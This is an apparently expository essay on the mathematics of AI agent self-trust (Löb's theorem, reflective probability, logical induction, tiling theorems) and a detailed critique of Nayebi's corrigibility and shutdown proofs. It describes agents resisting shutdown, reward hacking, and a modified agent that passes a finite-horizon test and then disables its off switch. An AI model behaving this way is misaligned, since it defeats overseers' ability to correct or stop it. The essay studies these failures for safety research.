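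The inference looks harmless, but Löb's theorem rules it out. For any T that includes basic arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. The proof has four steps:

1. Arithmetic can encode statements about proofs, including statements that refer to themselves. There is therefore a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together these give φ. T can formalize this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
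3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining the two, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By step 2, T also proves φ.

Let φ be "disabling the alarm is safe". If T proves that any proof of φ would be correct, then T proves φ, whether or not disabling the alarm is safe. A theory that proved all its own proofs correct would therefore prove every sentence, including "0 = 1". This creates the Löbian obstacle, in which the straightforward kind of agent can approve only successors with weaker axioms, and those successors can approve only successors with even weaker ones.

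Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also avoided it by constructing infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a set level. But they acknowledge that these constructions only partially address the underlying puzzles.

A also can't express its trust as "everything B concludes is true", because Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem shows that no consistent language of this strength can define truth for its own sentences. Suppose the language had a predicate True such that True('φ') holds exactly when φ does, where 'φ' is a numerical code for the sentence φ. The language would also contain a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", so True('G') would hold exactly when True('G') doesn't, which is a contradiction.

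MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* gives two standard responses. One is to discuss truth only in a separate, richer language. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. The language then has no way to test which ones these are, and there may be any number of them.

### A probability in place of truth

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a probabilistic reply. A function P gives each sentence a probability instead of a truth value, and the language can also make statements about P. P is coherent if it comes from a probability distribution over complete and consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence. These probabilities are degrees of belief, so an adversary has no coin tosses or randomly drawn cases to exploit.

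P still can't describe its own values exactly. Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P gives it less than 30%, the sentence is true, and an agent that knew this would have to give it 100%. If P gives it 30% or more, the sentence is false, and the agent would have to give it 0%.

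The four researchers therefore required only what others later called the outer reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The interval between a and b is open, so it excludes its endpoints. P can now give the sentence exactly 30%. An agent with these beliefs is certain that the value lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but doesn't know which side of 30% it is on. It gives a 30% chance that the value is just below 30%, which would make the sentence true. This is similar to the forecaster in step one who randomized between 49% and 51%.

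The agent can no longer make exact statements about its own probabilities. This is a small loss, and a reply in the discussion of the announcement compares it to how programmers avoid testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal.

The proof that such a P exists looks for an assignment that describes itself correctly:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments that give the axioms probability 1. Any mixture of two members is also a member, and the set is compact, which roughly means that it is closed and bounded.
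2. For any assignment Q in the set, list every true statement that Q gives some sentence a probability strictly between two fractions. Let f(Q) be the assignments that give probability 1 to everything on that list, read as statements about P.
3. Suppose Q₁, Q₂ and so on converge to Q, and members of f(Q₁), f(Q₂) and so on converge to P. Then P is in f(Q). This works because a value inside an open interval stays inside after a small enough change, whereas a value at the edge of a closed interval may slip out.
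4. Under these conditions, a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani's guarantees that some P is in f(P). This P gives probability 1 to the correct list of statements about itself.

The nonconstructive proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute one. Yudkowsky warned at the time that the Löbian obstacle was still unresolved. Resolving it would take a computable version and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent could use that version.

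### What the agent can believe about itself

The probabilistic reply escapes Tarski's theorem for someone who wants a language that can describe its own probabilities almost exactly, but trusting a successor requires more. Suppose A considers building a successor that uses the same P. The outer principle is a fact about P that we can state from outside, but A needs to believe the inner reflection principle, a general statement in its own language that whenever P assigns a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, P also assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does so.

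No coherent P that satisfies the outer principle can give A this belief, even to a small degree. Let R be the claim that P is coherent and satisfies the inner principle, and suppose P(R) > 0. Let G be the sentence "P gives this sentence a probability below 1".

1. Assume that R is true and that P('G') is below 1. By the inner principle, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is below 1. That statement is equivalent to G, so P('G') is 1, which is a contradiction.
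2. R therefore implies that P('G') is 1, which makes G false. R and G can't both be true.
3. It follows that P(G) is at most 1 − P(R), which is below 1.
4. By the outer principle, P then gives probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is below 1. Since this statement is equivalent to G, P(G) is 1, which contradicts step 3.

Assigning R even a one-in-a-million probability leads to the contradiction. A is therefore certain that R is false, although R is true of the P it uses. It also can't learn otherwise, because updating on evidence never raises a probability of zero. This result ended some researchers' hope of building up an agent's self-trust through repeated updating.

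Some coherent assignments give probability 1 to their own coherence and to the inner principle, but they violate the outer principle, so an agent using such an assignment would trust itself without justification. Allowing a small tolerance in the inner principle may not help either. One researcher recalled, without remembering the details, that Christiano had a proof against sufficiently small tolerances.

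*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead assigns some sentences only a range of probabilities. In the extreme case, the range runs from 0 to 1, which avoids the paradox but doesn't help an agent decide whether to build a successor.

### A button that nobody presses

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the difficulty as a dilemma. The strongest repairs to self-trust lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can let an agent put off a task forever because it always trusts its successors to do it. The second problem is called the procrastination paradox.

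Suppose there is an infinite line of agents, one acting at each time step. They all want someone to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. An agent must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will.

The agents form their beliefs by consulting a reflective oracle, a device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above p, even if that program consults the oracle itself. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, at random if necessary. This freedom avoids self-referential contradictions much as the open intervals did.

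Let bᵢ be the probability, implied by the oracle's answers, that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i asks about bᵢ₊₁ and presses the button if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1.

1. Suppose bᵢ is below 1 for some i.
2. Anyone who presses after agent i also counts towards bᵢ, so bᵢ₊₁ can't be higher than bᵢ and is also below 1.
3. Agent i therefore presses the button, which makes bᵢ equal to 1. This contradicts step 1.

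So every bᵢ is 1. But when bᵢ₊₁ is exactly 1, the oracle may give agent i an answer that leads it to wait, and may do this to every agent. The program for bᵢ checks whether agent i presses and otherwise defers to the program for bᵢ₊₁, which defers to the next, and so on without end. Every agent is certain that someone will press the button, and their probabilities are consistent with one another, but nobody presses it. Christiano's probabilistic logic fails in a similar way.

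Benja Fallenstein suggested requiring utility to be a continuous function of the actions, so that actions far enough in the future make very little difference. Discounting is one way to do this. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 now and loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. An agent that waits can get at most 0.9, so it presses at once. Discounting also prevents the agents from falsely expecting forever that a later one will press. If nobody presses and the first agent values its situation at 0.5, the second must value its own at 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the third at about 0.62. The eighth agent's value would exceed 1, which is impossible.

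The repair excludes some goals that people may have. Under this discounting, everything after the first 50 steps has only about 0.5% of the total weight. More generally, continuity requires that a civilization that flourishes for long enough and then dies out be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

A common objection is that infinite lines of agents don't exist, so failing on them is harmless. In a finite line, the last agent presses the button because it knows nobody comes after it. If each step has a 1% chance of being the last, waiting lowers the chance of success from 100% to at most 99%, so every agent prefers to press immediately. The objection therefore seems right about the button. The example still matters as a warning about consistency, because it shows that beliefs can satisfy every condition the theory imposes and still be false. People see at once that someone has to press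 the button, and those who take the paradox seriously want a theory of reasoning that captures this.

*Vingean Reflection* names two designs, parametric polymorphism and the consistency waterfall, that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It also raises the question of what else a design should provide, and one answer is that an agent should be able to trust its own reasoning.

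### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction weakens the standard in another way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit should give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

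The classical argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. A bookmaker who knows every logical consequence can do this to any reasoner with limited time, so Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bookmaker. They treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices from which no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Polynomial time means that the time needed to calculate the strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

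For example, suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, with a new digit each day. If these digits are unpredictable in practice, a trader who keeps selling the shares earns about 10 cents on each, on average. That profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this error. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard and, unlike the P from Kakutani's theorem, is computable.

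Their self-trust theorem is close to what A needs. Let φₙ be the claim under consideration on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. Roughly,

Pₙ(φₙ, given that P on day f(n) will exceed p) is at least p, with a shortfall that goes to zero as n grows.

Conditional on the inductor later assigning a claim a probability above 95%, its current probability for that claim should already be about 95% or higher. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at 95% with a gradual one, which again avoids the paradoxes of exact self-description, and it covers only sequences of claims that an efficient program can generate.

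The inductor itself believes the statement of trust, which the outer reflection principle could not provide. But A has to decide on a particular day, and the theorem doesn't give a day by which the shortfall will be small. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a finite profit from those days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's properties hold only asymptotically, with poor convergence bounds, or in the limit. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and stress that it isn't a method for making decisions.

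### Trust over a growing number of steps

An early tiling theorem for logical inductors extends trust from beliefs to actions. Each day, an agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, and takes the one with the higher expected utility according to its inductor. The theorem shows that, for any fixed k, the expected gain from handing the next k choices to another program shrinks to zero or becomes negative as time passes.

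Utility is again continuous, so later actions matter less and less. This alone would shrink the gain from any change to zero and make the theorem trivial. The theorem therefore rescales utility each day so that the day's choice always matters.

This is still far from trust in a more capable successor:

- The other program must be efficient enough for the inductor to work out its actions in advance, and those actions can't depend on the inductor's future prices. That leaves out a successor whose decisions the agent can't predict.
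- The agent gets no evidence about actions it doesn't take. This is a particular problem for rewriting its own code, which it may never have tried.
- The agent must expect "whatever action I choose" to be as good as the specific action it ends up choosing. An environment like Lattimore and Hutter's, which rewards only the action the agent doesn't take, breaks this assumption. The expected utility of choosing is then 0, while each specific action seems to be worth 1/2.
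- An agent that forgets part of its past can't always rely on its later judgement, because that judgement will lack information it has now.

The theorem also doesn't extend to a number of steps that grows with time. Trust over k steps depends on approximate equalities that each take time to become accurate. To trust itself over a longer period each day, the agent needs more of these equalities at once, and the newest ones may always be inaccurate. The theorem's exposition compares this to swimming to an island that keeps receding. A swimmer may believe that anyone who kept swimming would arrive, but stay on land for fear of giving up on the way.

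For example, suppose the equalities for k steps become accurate only on day 2^k. On day 1,000,000, the agent can trust itself for 19 steps. An agent planning for the next 1,000 days would have to wait until day 2^1000.

Small errors also add up over a long chain of successors. If each successor has an independent 99.9% chance of keeping a safeguard, the chance that the safeguard survives 1,000 successors is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Whether later improvements help depends on how fast they reduce the error rate.

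| Chance of losing the safeguard at step t | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/1,000 | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 1/(1,000 + t) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1/1,000 at first, then halved at every step | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The error goes to zero in the last two rows, but the errors have a finite sum only in the last row. A guarantee that errors vanish in the limit allows either case. A bound on the sum is more useful because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual chances, even when the failures aren't independent. The 37% figure does require independence. If all 1,000 successors share the same possible flaw, the safeguard's chance of surviving may be 99.9%. If exactly one successor is certain to fail, and each is equally likely to be that one, the chance of surviving is zero.

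Critics of this research point out that people predict their own behaviour well enough without any answer to Löb's theorem. One reply is that people don't modify themselves a billion times. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion modifications, the average risk per modification would have to be below about 1 in 100 billion. Ordinary judgement is unlikely to provide that much confidence, which is the main argument for wanting something close to proof.

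### Recent tiling theorems

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that agents that reason probabilistically trust their successors. A 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues takes up his observation and sketches several theorems to that effect for updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in.

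Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay on heads. Before the toss, though, committing to pay is worth $45 on average, so the agent has a reason to modify itself into one that pays. A UDT agent would pay without being modified.

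In one version of UDT, the agent chooses its entire policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without it. The proof is short, but we learn little about trust from it, because the agent has already made every later decision in that one calculation.

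In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, which can lead to coordination failures. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will press red. Such an agent might gain by modifying itself, so the theorem has to assume that these failures don't occur.

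The main proof considers a modification that changes exactly one other response:

1. By a fairness assumption, making the modification is worth the same as acting normally in a world where the other response is already the modified one.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of responses.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its own procedure chooses the other response to suit the best pair.
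4. By the coordination assumption, this is also the response the procedure would choose anyway. The agent knows that it follows this procedure, so the modification offers no advantage.

The third step depends on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent's estimate of how good its response will be must be at least as high as if it knew which response it would choose, though it doesn't have to know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They want tiling theorems to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do, and they say this assumption almost violates that principle. The proof also requires an agent to reason about its own expectations, which brings back the problems of self-reference.

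The conclusion only weakly serves the original safety purpose. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent, and an indifferent agent could remove a safeguard. Designers would need to add a rule that breaks ties in favor of keeping the safeguard. The theorem also preserves whatever goals the agent has, including bad ones.

Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction to make the assumptions more realistic. One difficulty is that UDT acts on an agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's can be almost anything. *Coherent Care*, an essay written in preparation for a further tiling theorem, calls UDT's need for a prior a real drawback, especially for trust between humans and AI systems, which may not even describe the world in the same terms.

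*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by allowing the agent to misjudge its future choices. The proof shows that these errors add up but are not amplified. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and each of the three main errors is at most 0.01, the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most 0.03. The paper then gives conditions under which learning drives the average of these errors over time to zero.

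Under one set of conditions, the agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It can learn the value of an irreversible self-modification without carrying it out, by trying the equivalent combination of ordinary actions. But the paper assumes that each combination has a fixed average reward, which excludes the traps in step five.

Like the averages in step five, this guarantee doesn't limit when the remaining errors happen. An agent that strongly prefers to modify itself on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number still meets it, and the modification on day 1 could permanently remove a safeguard.

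## All six steps applied to a proof that an agent accepts shutdown

Two papers by Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, contain an impossibility argument and a reply to it. One proves limits on how far anyone can align AI systems with human values. The other proves that a narrower goal, building an AI system that accepts shutdown, is achievable even if training leaves some errors.

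Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent normally has reasons to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. For example, an agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. Nayebi restates their criteria as follows:

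1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

When MIRI announced the 2015 paper, nobody had shown that any proposal met all five criteria. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructed agents that meet all five and a sixth. Nayebi's result also allows for errors in learning and planning, and for an agent that sees only part of its situation.

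In this example, a developer wants to run a capable AI system for a long time and rely on it to accept shutdown.

### Three barriers

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a communication problem. N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. For each objective, any two agents' expected scores must differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

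M · N² · log(1/ε) bits,

even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

For two agents, 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 27,000 bits ignoring constants, or roughly a page of text. A million objectives would take about three megabytes. The bound is prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if every state of a complex environment needs its own objective. For a narrower class of methods, the number of bits also grows with D, the number of states that an objective distinguishes. Nayebi's essay *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* calls this the bigger problem in practice.

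One objection is that a training set of 30 trillion tokens already contains about 10^15 bits. A model might learn most human values from it, and then need only a little more information to identify them. Nayebi correctly replies that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from, but bits from existing text are easy to obtain.

The next barrier concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose two agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and their beliefs differ by ν because of one rare state. Nayebi proves that they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start exchanging messages. In the worst case, ν shrinks exponentially with D. If D is 50, they could need about 5 × 10^21 samples, which would take 160,000 years at a billion samples per second. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally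 inevitable" in large state spaces. The proof shows that some rare states will go unchecked, but these lead to reward hacking only if something also seeks them out.

The last barrier, from the corrigibility paper, is that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof works like Alfonseca and colleagues' earlier argument from the halting problem, so designers can again avoid the result by choosing an agent that is easy to analyse. Nayebi is more concerned with agents that an attacker has modified, which the designers did not choose.

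### Five ranked terms

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) first proves that no single reward function makes an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain class. These environments contain an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the usual maximum, and an agent that maximizes reward will take that action.

The reply uses an off-switch game. Chance determines a hidden state, which the assistant and a human each observe only in part. The assistant sends a message and then acts at once, shuts itself down, or waits for approval. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off. A complete record of the round is called a history. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five terms:

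| Term | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down unasked | α₁ = 50 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as if the assistant had done nothing, otherwise negative | α₂ = 30 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 20 |
| Low impact | 0 if other goals remain as achievable as before, down to −1 | α₄ = 10 |
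| Task | Between −B and B, with B = 1 here | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must be far enough apart that each term outweighs the lower ones combined. In the example, the worst history in which the assistant waits is worth 50 − 20 − 10 − 1 = 19, and the best in which it doesn't wait is worth at most −50 + 20 + 1 = −29, so waiting is better by at least 48. Similar comparisons give a margin of 28 for telling the truth and 8 for avoiding impact, if any impact counts as −1. Nayebi's single-step theorem shows that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, has no impact penalty and only then maximizes the task term.

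If the low-impact term averages over 100 other goals and the assistant ruins one of them, the penalty is only 0.01. The weight α₄ would then have to exceed 200.

The next theorem allows for errors. Let ε_model be the largest difference between the learned and the true weighted sum in any history, and let ε_ctrl be the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best one. With Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the three margins,

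Pr(violation) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

A violation is any failure to wait, lie or impact penalty. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 0.9%.

The multi-step theorem covers T rounds, in which the assistant may also create other agents. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per round. The bound becomes

Pr(any violation) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) · (Σ 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀)) · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

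where ε₀ = 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), B_max is the sum of the weights (with α₅ multiplied by B), and every margin must exceed ε₀.

For agents that an attacker may have modified, Nayebi considers only violations within a fixed number of steps, H. The paper states that a fast randomized test can then decide whether the probability of such a violation is zero, without revealing the model's weights or users' data.

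### Nayebi's case for the approach

Nayebi argues that impossibility results for ideal agents are useful because designers can learn from them what to avoid. If perfectly rational agents with noiseless communication can't efficiently agree on a huge set of values, real people and AI systems should not try to. Designers should instead choose a small set of values and test the most safety-critical situations rather than trying to cover every situation.

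Corrigibility suits this plan because it needs only five terms, and people can support it without agreeing on ethics. An ordinary RLHF reward can serve as the task term. The error bound gives developers a target tolerance, and a fixed horizon resembles existing safety tests, which are repeatable and cover thousands of tokens. Nayebi acknowledges in the final version that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

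This is a reasonable research plan. The six steps test whether the theorems already provide what the developer wants.

### Step one: what the probability covers

The proof clearly specifies the probability of a violation. It is taken over the draw of the hidden state, both players' observations and any randomness in their choices, and the bound holds for every distribution of hidden states.

The learning error is less clear. The abstract says that each term may be "learned to mean-squared error ε". A mean requires a distribution, and the abstract doesn't name one. Both error theorems instead assume

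max over h of |learned utility(h) − true utility(h)| ≤ ε_model,

with h ranging over all histories. This is a worst-case condition, so the theorems pass the first step, but the abstract describes a weaker assumption than the one they need.

The reply also covers different cases from the impossibility result. Nayebi's multi-step agent still maximizes the discounted sum of a single weighted total. Nayebi argues that it avoids the impossibility result because the weights make safety dominate the task. But a large enough constant reward would outweigh all five terms. The agent is safe from this because no action in the game can replace the five terms that make up its rewards. To answer the original result, the theorem would have to hold in a game that includes the reward-replacing action.

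### Step two: typical runs and rare violations

The error theorems don't depend on a typical case, so they pass this step too, but the finite-horizon test fails it. In Nayebi's July 2025 proof, the verifier runs the agent many times, adds noise to protect privacy, and outputs "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. An agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would normally pass the test, although the proposition defines "safe" as having exactly zero probability of a violation.

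More runs would not fix this. Suppose an agent picks random values for 100 yes-or-no variables and disables its switch only if they solve a given logic puzzle. Under the paper's definition, the agent is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. If there is exactly one solution, the agent misbehaves in about one run in 10^30, which is too rare for sampling to find. A fast test for safety would therefore also decide quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe no fast method can do that, even a randomized one. Nayebi's result about rare states supports the same conclusion.

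A weaker claim would pass. As in the earlier testing example, 30,000 runs with no failures and no added noise would support the claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 10,000 in the environment tested.

### Step three: the agent helps select its own histories

In the proof of the single-step theorem, the probability of a history is a product of factors that include the agent's policy, so the agent's choices change how often each history occurs. In the multi-step game, its actions also influence which hidden states come next.

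This makes an average learning error unreliable. Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally weighted states, each standing for one possible history. The learned low-impact term is exactly right in all but 100 of them, where an irreversible step looks harmless and the error is 1. The mean squared error is

100 · 1² / 1,000,000 = 10^−4.

A randomly chosen state has a 0.01% chance of being one of the 100 bad ones. But if those states also offer the highest task reward, a planner that maximizes the learned utility will choose one whenever it can. If it can always reach one, the probability of a violation rises to 100%.

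The theorems' assumptions exclude this example. The maximum error in the low-impact term is 1, so ε_model is at least 10 after weighting. The planning assumption also excludes it, because Nayebi measures ε_ctrl against the true utility, and a policy that always takes the irreversible step falls at least 8 short of the best policy. The theorems therefore pass the third step for selection by the agent's own planner, but a developer who has only achieved a small mean squared error can't use them.

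An attacker who modifies the agent is a different selector. The five terms may then be gone, leaving only the finite-horizon test. An agent that behaves well for H steps and disables its switch at step H + 1 is safe by that test's definition. Repeating the test helps only if the agent can't tell when a new test begins. A favourable verdict would require a proof that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on whether someone is testing it.

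### Step four: how much selection the bound survives

The bound holds under any amount of selection by the planner if the maximum error is limited, but it fails under the example's 10,000-fold selection if only the mean squared error is limited. The table shows what the single-step formula gives for different measures of the same error, with the example weights and no planning error.

| Figure used for the low-impact term | Resulting bound on violations |
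|---|---|
| Mean squared error, 0.0001 | 0.07% |
| Root-mean-square error, 0.01 | 7% |
| Maximum error, 1 | 726%, so no guarantee |

Only the last row uses the formula correctly. The first two rows are wrong whenever the planner can reach the bad states. To guarantee a maximum error of 0.01 from the mean squared error alone, developers would need to reduce that mean to 10^−10, a million times lower than in the example.

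The proof uses the maximum error only to limit the average error under two policies, the agent's own and a version of it with the violations replaced by safe behaviour. The same conclusion could follow from the weaker assumption that the average error is small under those two policies, and developers could check that assumption by sampling histories from both. They would have to know the true value of each term in those histories, and the agent would have to behave the same way when nobody was checking.

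The planning assumption also needs to change. Developers don't have the true utility, so they can only compare a policy with the best one according to the learned utility. If the learned utility is off by at most ε_model, a policy that falls ε short of the best on the learned utility falls at most ε + 2ε_model short on the true utility, so the published bound still holds under this more practical definition. This conversion also fails if only the mean squared error is bounded.

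### Step five: late mistakes hardly count

Nayebi's multi-step theorem bounds the probability of any violation during the whole run, which is the right kind of guarantee for irreversible mistakes. But the bound is useful only for very short runs. If γ is 0.05 and the bound for a single round is one in a million, each further round adds a term 20 times as large as the one before, so the bound is 17% after five rounds and more than 100% after six. Nayebi's essay says the failure probability grows linearly. This is true of the errors, but the bound grows exponentially.

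Because of discounting, a violation in the fifth round counts only 1/160,000 as much as one in the first, so an agent can be almost optimal overall and still behave badly in later rounds.

A higher γ would slow this growth, but the proof doesn't allow one. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and B_max is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are larger. The margin can therefore exceed ε₀ only if γ is below 1/9, and the other margins lower that limit to 1/11. At γ = 1/11, a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Nayebi's July 2025 proof gives a limit of 1/3, but reaches it by raising α₄ without raising the weights that must stay above it.

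For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping (capping) the rewards. If all rewards lie between −c and c, correcting a violation gains at most 2c now, while the possible loss later is 2cγ/(1 − γ). The possible loss is at least as large as the maximum gain when γ is 1/2 or more, so the proof would still fail for agents that plan far ahead.

A reader of the essay raised a related objection. An agent that strictly ranks its goals and is uncertain about the future may think only about the top goal, because even a tiny chance of improving it outweighs everything else. Nayebi replied that the safety terms are one-step checks. Waiting satisfies the deference term whatever happens later, and only the task term depends on future outcomes. The reader agreed that this works in the formalism, but thought it would be hard to build an AI system that is short-sighted in the right way.

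The agent in the theorem maximizes the discounted sum of all five terms, but the reply describes a more promising one. If that agent judged the safety terms only by the current round, only future task reward could compete with them. With a γ of 0.99, that reward could differ by at most 198, so an α₄ above 200 would be enough if the other weights rose with it. A theorem for this agent would also have to assume that it is nearly optimal from each round onwards, not just in total. The bound would then grow only linearly with the number of rounds, so a risk of one in a million per round would add up to at most 0.1% over 1,000 rounds.

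Nayebi also considers gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If no violation occurs, the probability that the loss ever exceeds λ during T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For ten rounds and a λ of 0.9, the bound allows a 96% chance of losing more than 90% of control. The bound is weak because it assumes that control can change by as much as 1 per round. If control could change by at most 0.01 per round, the same inequality would limit that chance to less than 2% over 1,000 rounds.

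### Step six: relying on the switch

The developer wants a system that will actually shut down. Nayebi's game assumes part of this in its rules. The action carried out is "off" if either player selects it, and the agents that the assistant creates inherit the five terms exactly. The theorems therefore show that the assistant has a reason to wait for approval, but not that the switch will work or that these successors will inherit the terms accurately. To serve the developer's purpose, the game would need to include switches that sometimes fail and successors that inherit the terms with some error. Even small errors can add up, as the earlier example of 1,000 successors showed.

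Waiting for approval is also only as useful as the human's answer. Nayebi gives an example in which acting is worth −2, shutting down −1, and the human always approves. The assistant is perfectly corrigible and always produces the worse result. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant human, who switches the assistant off whenever they expect acting to be worse than shutdown. This assumption is demanding if the assistant proposes actions that people can't evaluate.

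In the single-step game, vigilance guarantees a benefit if the errors are small and shutdown isn't harmful on average. The multi-step version requires a much stronger condition, g ≥ B, where g is the lowest expected task utility in any history without a violation and B is the most that any action can be worth. Every such history would have to be as good as possible, and even then the formula allows no error. The proof needs this condition because it assumes that an immediate shutdown could be worth as much as B in every round. If shutdown were known to be worth 0 and g were 0.2, a similar argument would leave some room for error.

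Meeting all five criteria may not be enough. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes an agent that provably satisfies them and is still less corrigible than its designers would want. Another reader asked Nayebi whether the terms should explicitly rule out killing everyone, since that would leave nobody to correct the system. Nayebi answered that the low-impact term can include human survival among the goals it protects. A developer who takes this advice should give survival a large weight in that term, because in a plain average over 100 goals, losing it would count no more than losing any other.
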